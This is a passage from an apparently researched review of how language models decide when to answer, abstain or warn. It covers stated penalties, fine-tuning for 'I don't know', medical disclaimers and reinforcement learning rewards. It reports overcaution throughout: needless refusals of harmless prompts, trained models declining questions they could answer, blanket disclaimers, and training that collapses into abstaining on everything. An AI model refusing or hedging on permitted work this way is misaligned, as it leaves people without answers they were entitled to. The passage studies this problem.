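The whole benchmark depends on how the models judge harm. To check those judgments, Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students make the same kind of comparison on 1,500 of the questions. The students' ranking correlated with the models' ranking at 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The agreement also held among questions from the same source, so it did not come only from ranking medicine above trivia. The models' ranking is therefore a reasonable first approximation of what educated people consider harmful, although students are not clinicians or lawyers, and neither ranking could account for what a reader would do with the answer.

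The ranking is more reliable than the cost values. Lei and colleagues fixed the median cost at 2 because research on money finds that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, but that finding is weak evidence about medical harm. The ratios between costs are also doubtful. In their statistical model, a ratio reflects how consistently judges pick one question over another. If every judge agreed that an error of 10 ml is slightly worse than one of 9 ml, the fitted costs could be far apart even though the harms are almost equal.

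Several of the judge models, including Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, were also among the 20 models tested. They did not assign costs to their own answers, and combining several judges limits the influence of any one. Even so, a model may score better on a scale that reflects its own judgments of harm.

The ranking of the 20 models changed little when Lei and colleagues varied the penalty for a needless refusal between 0.5 and 4 points, but it changed substantially from 16 points upward. At high penalties, Sol rose and the cautious Gemini 3.5 Flash fell. The finding that a more accurate model can make worse decisions holds over a reasonable range of penalties, but which model is best depends on how much a needless refusal harms the user.

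### Telling the model the penalty

When the prompt states the penalty for a mistake, a model only has to estimate its chance of being right and apply the rule, without judging the stakes itself.

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with stated answer thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error). With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. They also scored higher when the prompt stated the penalty. At a penalty of 1 point, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and the other three models' scores rose by 0.03 to 0.13.

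When the prompt gave a simpler rule, with no penalty and an instruction to guess, the share of questions the smaller GPT-5-mini left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%.

But the four larger models did not abstain enough. They all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. They may have overestimated their chances of being right or raised their thresholds too little, but the scores do not show which.

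*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* separates them better because it also records each model's stated confidence. Its test, RiskEval, covers ten models and penalties of up to 100 points, with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (math problems). A model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure when the penalty is 100. But the abstention rate hardly rose with the penalty.

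The researchers then ignored the models' decisions about whether to answer and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 and above. On this scale, abstaining on every question scores 0, and getting every question wrong scores between −0.91 and −0.99.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
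|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | 0.00 |

The improvement in the last column measures what the models lost by not acting on their own confidence. The remaining loss comes from the confidence itself, which was far too high for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next. GPT-5-nano's score reached almost exactly zero, probably because its confidence was so low that the threshold rejected nearly every answer. This is better than losing points, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is more favorable on GPQA Diamond, where the models knew more and the same procedure raised GPT-5-mini's average score over all penalties from 0.25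 to 0.32.

The prompt may explain part of the failure. It asked models for their "best answer", which discourages abstention, and models had to work out from the penalty how confident they needed to be to answer. A second version instructed them to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this made almost no difference, so unclear instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Models can also be too cautious. Moon points out that in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. Even a random guess among the four options would have been right 25% of the time.

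### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A model that often abstains may appear to follow a scoring rule when it is reacting to the wording. Moon varied the wording and the threshold separately to distinguish the two. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA.

At a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

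Moon's consistency test is useful because it doesn't require knowing a model's true confidence. A model that estimates it has a 70% chance of being right about a question should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.75 and above. Whatever its estimate, it should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one, unless the stated threshold changes the estimate. Without the "I abstain" line, the models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did it on 40.1%. Some of these reversals may be noise. Passing the test also proves little, because a model that always abstains will pass. With the line, inconsistencies fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%, mostly because the models declined almost every question.

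The models might have failed only because they had no good estimate of their chances of being correct. Moon therefore showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct (70%, for example), and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under the rule. At 70%, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

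They did better, at 0.182, when the prompt described the same choice without an actual question and answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with a real question. But when these two models had to decide whether to abstain from their own answers and were given no probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Evidently, a model that can apply the rule to a given probability may not apply it to its own uncertainty.

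### Applying the threshold outside the model

Software can make the comparison instead. In Moon's version, the model gives its best answer with no option to abstain, then judges that answer to produce a P(True) score. Moon used questions with known answers to convert each score into the share of similarly scored answers that were right. The software returns the answer only if the converted score is above the threshold.

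| Threshold | Answered with the "I abstain" line | Correct among these | Answered with the external threshold | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Raising the external threshold can only lower coverage. On a scale where an abstention earns credit equal to the threshold, the external threshold clearly did better than the prompt at 0.5, where the prompt made the models withhold many answers worth giving. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be certain, and at 0.9 neither method did much better or worse than never answering.

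These results depend on a conversion fitted to questions from the same collections as the test questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the software let through 29% of answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than never answering. With the collections swapped, the software was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5.

This pattern suggests that the same P(True) score meant a higher chance of being right on TriviaQA than on PopQA. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 80% of the time on TriviaQA but only 60% of the time on PopQA. Software calibrated on TriviaQA would treat such a PopQA answer as 80% reliable and pass it on at a 75% threshold. Holding back too few answers, as happened here, is the more dangerous kind of error. A likely reason for the difference is that Moon sampled PopQA evenly from popular to obscure subjects, and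 a model can find its own answer plausible even when it knows little about an obscure subject.

### Training on stated thresholds

Moon also tried to teach OLMo 3 7B, one of the open models, to apply the threshold itself. For 2,276 TriviaQA questions, the training examples included a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, and included an answer only when the converted P(True) score exceeded it. Other examples had no threshold and always included an answer.

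The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9, but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold absent from training. It had learned something about the two training thresholds, but not that it should answer more questions when the threshold is lower. Its caution was also fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%.

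Training with four thresholds worked better. Coverage fell from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and inconsistent decisions almost disappeared. At 0.4 and 0.6, thresholds not used in training, the model also scored better than it would have by always abstaining. But asking for a short reply still made it answer 93% of questions at 0.75. This was a single training run, and it used more examples as well as more thresholds, so it is unclear which helped. A small model can therefore learn to respond to a number in the prompt, but this may depend on the rest of the prompt staying much the same.

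### A missing ability or an unsuitable test

These experiments may show that language models cannot weigh stakes, or they may have missed an ability that larger models would show in realistic conversations, because they used small models and artificial scoring rules.

The results from frontier models count against the strongest form of the first reading, that the artificial rule prevents every model from responding to the threshold. Kalai and colleagues' models abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon's small models did not, although the rule was worded almost identically. Moon also ran the four finished small models on a checked version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. The comparison doesn't show that size is the cause, since the frontier models also reasoned before answering and had different training. OLMo 3.1 32B, four times as large as any of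 Moon's main models, abstained about equally often at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (66%, 67% and 66% of questions).

The second reading is harder to test because ordinary conversations aren't scored. A model could ignore a sentence about 75% credit and still be careful about a baby's dose. UtilityBench comes closest to testing this, since the cost of a mistake varies by question and isn't stated in the prompt. The two models that Lei and colleagues examined closely did not become more cautious as that cost rose. But most of its questions don't say who is asking or what the answer is for, so they give a model little reason to treat one error as worse than another.

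The experiments here suggest that frontier models can adjust to a stated threshold, though not by enough. None of them shows a model setting a suitable threshold by itself. A more direct test would be to ask a model the ibuprofen question once as part of a quiz and once on behalf of a parent. If the model added a warning only for the parent, the stakes would be the most likely reason.

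## Teaching abstention from examples

Developers can make a chatbot more cautious by fine-tuning it on cautious replies. They collect questions, pair some with an abstention, refusal or warning and the rest with an ordinary answer, and train the model to imitate both. The examples don't include the reason one question got a cautious reply and another didn't. The model can pick up any pattern that separates the two groups, so what it learns depends heavily on how the developers sorted the questions.

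### Sorting questions by subject

The easiest way for a model to separate questions to refuse from questions to answer is by subject. If all the refusals in a training set respond to questions about violence, while the ordinary answers are about cooking and software, the word "kill" predicts a refusal about as well as a harmful intention does. A model that learned only the word would fit the examples. *XSTest* (2023) tests for this problem with safe prompts that contain alarming words, and attributes the needless refusals to "lexical overfitting". A model that refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a program, is reacting to the word "kill". One suggested remedy is to train on contrasting examples, in which the same words appear in both harmful and harmless requests.

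Such refusals have become uncommon in some models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, found that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of the safe XSTest prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%. But several models refused more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal, which has 80,000 prompts in ten common categories of refusal according to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026). A developer who tested only on OR-Bench could therefore overlook a model's sensitivity to particular words.

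These tests concern requests that sound harmful, but a training set with warnings on every medical answer and no others would teach the same kind of shortcut.

A small experiment suggests that the wording of a risk can also affect an agent's caution. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) gave agents seven document tasks that they should not have completed because of a litigation hold, a legal restriction on the documents. One version of each task explicitly warned of the risk, and the other stated the same restriction as a fact. The table shows how often each model held back.

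| Model | Explicit warning | Factual description | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 0% | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% | 0.50 |

Only the DeepSeek result is statistically significant, and in a second environment DeepSeek's difference was zero. Seven tasks are too few to show how common the effect is. If the effect is real, it matters for the parent asking about ibuprofen, who will say the baby is five months old and weighs 7 kg but probably won't add that a wrong dose would be dangerous.

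### Medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers, a form of caution based on subject, have become much rarer on one measure. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The rate was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in general that year.

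The older disclaimers were also poorly matched to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which used them most in the comparison's early years, included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar decline in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Those results alone would bring the average for the four 2025 models to about 10%.

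Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) found far more caution when they sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 for *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. Of the 908 replies, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately excluded this kind of advice, so models may have largely stopped writing "I am not a doctor" while continuing to write "see a doctor". The questions also differed, since the patients in the Reis study all described undiagnosed symptoms.

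The definition doesn't explain every difference. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers included a statement that it could not give formal medical advice or a diagnosis. Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1 to 2% for late-2024 OpenAI models on X-rays and skin images. The format of a question can matter too. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of 250 text answers but only 28% of 50 answers about images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every text answer but in none of its answers about images.

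Disclaimers can be frequent without being informative. The four models in Reis and colleagues' study gave more urgent advice to patients with more urgent symptoms, but three of them usually recommended a professional even when two raters had judged that self-care or a delayed visit would be enough. The study didn't check whether the advice was correct. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined harm using ten invented cases. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with the share that were potentially harmful.

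Sharma and colleagues recommend that every medical answer include a disclaimer adapted to the severity of the case. This would remind people that they are talking to a program. But like Claude's warnings on every antibiotic dose, it would not help them spot a wrong answer.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

A developer can instead sort questions by whether the model answers them correctly. In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

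1. Ask the model a large set of questions with known answers.
2. Grade each reply.
3. Keep the correct replies and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the resulting pairs.

Two questions about ibuprofen can get different labels. If the model correctly explains what the drug does but gives the wrong dose, it trains on its own explanation for the first question and on "I don't know" for the second. Another model might get the opposite labels.

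The approach goes back to Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. Using three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, they divided the training questions into those the model answered correctly and those it didn't. Their main method keeps every question and its correct answer, then adds a question about whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its own knowledge. The example ends with "I am sure" if the original model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer.

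The main method is closer to a verification warning, because it gives the reader an answer along with a sign of doubt. However, it doesn't tell the reader what to check, and it has only two levels of confidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether R-Tuning carried over to other subjects. They trained on half the subject areas in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and tested on the other half. They measured average precision, which is higher when the model is more confident in its correct answers than its wrong ones, but also tends to rise when the model gets more answers right. The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions.

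| Model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, ordinary | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six comparisons, but by a wide margin only with the largest model. Zhang and colleagues call the ability to decline a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. The results for LLaMA-13B support this, but those for the smaller models do not do so consistently. OpenLLaMA-3B scored about as well on MMLU as guessing among four options would, so it had little knowledge to distinguish from guesses.

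After R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B declined 95.5% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, compared with 34.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that declined every question would have scored 100%, as it would in Anthropic's tests of missing tools.

A second version of the method needs no answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers get the "unsure" label. This did better than the original in eight of twelve comparisons. Always labeling half the questions "unsure" is crude, though, because if a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, at least 30% of all the examples will pair a question it got right with "I am unsure".

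### Outdated labels and over-refusal

The labels describe what the model knew before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can change what it knows. R-Tuning's examples include the correct answers to questions the model got wrong, so the model may learn some of those answers while also learning to express uncertainty about them. It may also forget facts that the labels still mark as known. The labels become further outdated if a developer trains the model more or replaces it with a larger one. Grading the new model's answers would fix this, but each round takes time and computation.

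The answer key can also become outdated. If it contains the old NHS rule on spacing ibuprofen doses, training teaches a model that gives the newer interval to say "I don't know" and reinforces the old rule in a model that repeats it.

Even fresh labels are noisy when the model answers each question only once. Suppose it has a 60% chance of answering each of two similar questions correctly. The two questions will get opposite labels 48% of the time, although the model knows both equally well. Fine-tuning on such labels cannot teach a clear boundary. "I don't know" is also easy to learn because the same few words recur across thousands of examples. The model is therefore likely to over-refuse, declining questions it could have answered correctly.

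Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, measured this effect by applying the four-step recipe, which they call knowledge probing, to eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong answers fell from 40.5% to 5.7% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 55.5% to 33.5%. The trained model stopped answering about 40% of the questions it used to get right. For Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, the figure was about 17%.

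Llama 3's developers had already used knowledge probing, and their models show a slight effect. Before any further training, the two Llama models declined 15.2% and 5.3% of the TriviaQA questions, while the other six models each declined at most 4.0%.

### Training a model to question its own answer

Altinisik and colleagues developed VeriFY to reduce hallucinations without so much over-refusal. It trains a model to write out a short check before replying. They built each training example, called a verification trace, in five stages:

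1. The model answers the original question.
2. A stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, writes a related question that tests the answer.
3. The first model answers the related question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. The stronger model judges whether the first and second answers to the original question agree.

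If they agree, the example ends with the answer. If not, it ends with a statement that the model doesn't have enough knowledge.

In one example, the model is asked who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, and it answers Eisenhower. When asked which leader held office in the year the strip began, it answers Truman, and it then changes its original answer to Truman. Truman is correct, but the example still ends in an abstention because the method treats conflicting answers as a sign of doubt and doesn't rely on the second answer as a correction.

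Altinisik and colleagues tried nine ways of writing the related question, such as rephrasing the original or asking about something that would follow if the answer were true. Rephrasing worked best overall of any single method. Combining up to four methods helped, but adding more did not.

These examples create a problem for fine-tuning, which makes every word of an example more probable. Training on the Peanuts example would teach the model to write "Eisenhower" as its first answer. VeriFY avoids this by leaving wrong answers out of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In the version called minimal masking, the loss is

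ℒ = −Σ log p(t | everything before t),

where the sum runs over every token t outside the wrong answers. "Eisenhower" stays in the text, so the model learns to write the next question and notice the conflict after such a mistake, but training does not reward the mistake itself. A stricter version, span masking, leaves out everything up to and including the last wrong answer. Both versions usually gave a better balance of correct answers and abstentions than training on the full text.

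Altinisik and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA and tested on three other collections. HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts, NQ-Open has questions people typed into a search engine, and FreshQA, in its November 2025 version, has questions about current knowledge. The table gives the percentages of all questions that Gemma-2-9B answered correctly and incorrectly; it declined the rest. The VeriFY results are for minimal masking.

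| Questions | Before training, right / wrong | Knowledge probing, right / wrong | VeriFY, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.0 / 22.0 | 64.3 / 6.9 | 74.3 / 9.7 |
| HotpotQA | 37.0 / 46.7 | 15.7 / 8.5 | 30.2 / 23.7 |
| NQ-Open | 49.7 / 43.2 | 30.1 / 12.6 | 43.7 / 24.3 |
| FreshQA | 44.0 / 44.0 | 26.2 / 12.8 | 38.4 / 27.6 |

VeriFY roughly halved the errors on HotpotQA and cut them by more than a third on NQ-Open and FreshQA, while keeping most of the correct answers. Some of what the model learned from trivia therefore carried over to these new collections. But of the answers it still gave, 36% were wrong on NQ-Open, 42% on FreshQA and 44% on HotpotQA, compared with about 12% on TriviaQA. The model abstained more on harder questions, but not enough to keep its answers equally reliable.

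By the paper's own figures, knowledge probing left far fewer wrong answers on these collections than VeriFY did, although the paper states that VeriFY reduces hallucinations more. VeriFY's advantage was that it preserved more correct answers. Which method is better therefore depends on L, the penalty for an error. If abstaining scores zero, knowledge probing has the higher score on all three new collections once L exceeds about 1.2, and on TriviaQA once L exceeds about 3.6. VeriFY would suit a quiz app better. For a question about an infant's dose, with L = 19, knowledge probing would do less damage than VeriFY, and never answering would be better than either.

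VeriFY also did only slightly better than comparing several sampled answers, which needs no training. On a score that combines reliability with the share of known answers kept, Gemma-2-9B got 66.1 on HotpotQA with VeriFY and 65.6 with sampling. The differences were 2.1 points on NQ-Open and 1.5 on FreshQA. VeriFY's practical benefit is that the trained model writes one longer reply instead of several.

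Like sampling, the method misses errors that a model makes every time. Altinisik and colleagues kept a training example only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second disagreed. They discarded cases where the model gave the same wrong answer twice, so the training data contains no examples of abstaining in those cases.

The model checks its answer only against its own memory, even though the training text describes this as verification. A chatbot trained this way should not tell the parent that it has verified the dose, because recalling the same dose twice does not give the parent a reason to skip the leaflet.

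The labels depend closely on the model that produced them. In a further experiment, Gemma-2-2B abstained appropriately on at least 19.6% of the TriviaQA questions when trained on its own traces, compared with 3.4% when trained on traces from Qwen2.5-3B and 3.1% on traces from the larger Gemma-2-9B. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that doubt transfers poorly between model families. The Gemma-2-9B result suggests that differences in knowledge matter too, because a larger model's traces treat as known many facts that a smaller model doesn't have. Developers who reuse an old dataset for a new model risk the same mismatch.

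### Labels based on sources and dates

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made abstention data for six open models that it trained and released. The largest has 375 billion parameters.

The process starts with passages from public sources. A language model writes six short factual questions about each passage, with answers and supporting quotations. Automatic filters remove questions that make no sense without the passage, and another check confirms that the passage supports each answer. A language model then decides whether each question keeps its answer or gets the label [IDK], for "I don't know".

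A question gets [IDK] if its answer depends on a particular record, product, version or jurisdiction, or on an unstated date. Examples include questions about the calories in a product and about current policies or statistics. The choice doesn't depend on what the trained model knows, so questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts keep their answers, even if the facts are obscure.

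Under this distinction, the volume of ibuprofen and "this is the current guideline" in the parent's question could both get [IDK], while the statement that ibuprofen lowers fever would keep its answer. The labels can therefore mark a claim that needs checking even when the model's answer would be graded correct, since a model can be right about a guideline today and wrong after the next revision.

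But the label is too coarse for this conversation, where asking about the bottle or giving a warning would help the parent more than abstaining. The developers also wrote each training question to stand alone, so a model that learns to decline every question about a product might still decline after the parent pastes in the leaflet, unless other training teaches it to use the document.

The developers then generated four replies to each question, using a prompt that allows abstention. They kept abstentions and fully correct answers, and discarded wrong and partly correct answers. A question can therefore appear in the data with both an answer and an abstention. *K2-Horizon* doesn't name the model that wrote these replies, but most of the supervised training data came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. If the abstentions did too, they reflect the limits of those models' knowledge.

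The released 375-billion-parameter K2 model correctly answered 23.0% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. It avoided a wrong answer on 74.7% of the rest, usually by abstaining, so it got about 19% of all questions wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna got 42.7% right but about 53% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per error, K2 would score higher than Luna despite giving far fewer correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5, with 40.1% right and about 24% wrong, would beat both, so a model can make fewer errors without sacrificing factual recall.

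The rate of avoided errors was 15.1% before post-training. It rose to 34.9% after the developers applied reinforcement learning, part of which rewarded abstention, and merged several specialized models. Most of the remaining rise to 74.7% came with a final round of supervised fine-tuning. This is encouraging for training on examples, but the developers didn't test the abstention data separately from everything else in that round. They also took the prompt for the training replies from AA-Omniscience, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that prompt. Moon's experiments showed how much abstention can change with the wording.

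### Written principles

Some developers also describe the behavior they want in general terms and use the description in training. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also lists needless caveats as a failure of overcautious models. It prefers judgment to rigid rules because, for example, a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. Requiring a disclaimer on every medical answer could have the same effect.

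The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidance for model behavior, dealt with stakes more directly. They advised models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to do so more readily when an error could have serious consequences. They ranked responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The four-action example gives the same order at high stakes if the reader always checks, with values of 1, 0.7, 0, −0.3 and −19. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization and honesty, and removed much of its detailed style guidance. It reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

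This guidance covers what the training sets leave out. R-Tuning and VeriFY treat a quiz question and a question about a baby's dose alike, and neither trains the model to account for whether a search tool is available. But a principle about expressing doubt helps only when the model is uncertain. Developers could use graded answers and source-dependent questions to find the claims that need caution, then use the written principles to decide whether the example reply should be an abstention, a question about the bottle, or the dose with a warning.

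## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate cautious replies that developers chose in advance. In reinforcement learning, developers must instead decide how much to reward "I don't know". Chow's rule gives the right reward for a perfectly rational model. Real training is less predictable, and a small change in the reward can turn a model that never abstains into one that always does.

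### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several replies to each question, and a program scores them. A reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, anything else earns 0, and the model writes eight replies: one correct answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions. Subtracting the average reward of 0.125 gives the correct answer an advantage of +0.875 and each of the other replies −0.125, so training discourages abstentions as much as errors. If none of the eight replies is correct, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. An abstention therefore never has a positive advantage, but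 a lucky guess can. Kalai and colleagues described the same incentive in benchmark grading.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and rewarded only answers that matched the answer key. For the test, they deleted the passages that stated the answer, so the model should have abstained. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but on only 3 to 14% after 100 steps, depending on the run.

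The same reward can make a model more accurate. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on questions that people had typed into a search engine, and both stopped abstaining altogether. Llama 3.1 8B had rarely abstained before training. Its correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. The loss of abstention did more harm to Qwen2.5-7B, which had abstained on 32.5% of the questions. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%.

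### Adding a penalty for errors

The obvious correction is a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. The penalty λ is the L of Chow's rule, with no penalty for abstention, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the answer's probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.9 at λ = 9. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 at λ = 1 and 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 at λ = 9.

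Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether stating a penalty for errors in the prompt would be enough to make models abstain. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, that each error would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at 100 points.

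Some models abstain more when the prompt states a penalty. The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested did so as the penalty rose. *I-CALM* (2026) found the same effect in GPT-5 mini, which also made fewer errors when it did answer. Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that prompts cannot override what training has taught is therefore too strong as a general claim. But even the models that respond to a stated penalty tend to adjust too little, which is a reason to put the penalty into training.

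### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues call their training method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained separate copies of a model, each with its own fixed λ. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

| λ in training | Answer threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
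| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of λ = 1 removed almost half of the errors and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point. Higher penalties lost more correct answers for each error they avoided. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 reduced errors by another 2.4 percentage points but reduced correct answers by 19. A high penalty is still worthwhile if errors are harmful enough. When an error loses 10 points, the λ = 10 model scores about 0.35 per problem and the λ = 0 model about −0.26.

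The ordering also held on medical questions, where errors come more from missing knowledge than from faulty reasoning. A smaller model trained at λ = 5 on short exam questions from MedMCQA answered only 7% of new ones, but got 87% of those right. On the much longer clinical cases in MedQA, which it had not been trained on, it answered 6% and got 86% of those right. The model's tendency to abstain carried over to a different format of medical question, but it left almost all the questions unanswered.

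A parent and a quiz player need different thresholds. To see whether one model could apply both, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on MATH with a penalty that varied at random among 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and appeared in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points from lowest to highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. If a model does not use the number in the prompt, it is in effect training on the average penalty, 3.6. A copy trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the model with the penalty in its prompt, which had therefore probably learned little more than how to act under the average penalty.

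Software can combine the separate models by sending a problem to the λ = 10 model first and, if it abstains, to the models trained at 5, 2, 1 and finally 0, until one answers. On MATH this gave 90.0% correct answers with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, but it brought wrong answers back up to 10.0% because the last model never abstains. For a question about an infant's dose, the software should stop after the first model, so it has to identify such questions.

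### How training collapses into silence

At λ = 20, the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on logic puzzles abstained on everything. The advantages within a group of eight replies show how this can happen. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, shown in the last column.

| Eight replies | Type of reply | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 9 | After division, at either λ |
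|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Abstention | +0.75 | +6.75 | +1.73 |
| | Wrong | −0.25 | −2.25 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 7 abstentions | Correct | +0.88 | +0.88 | +2.65 |
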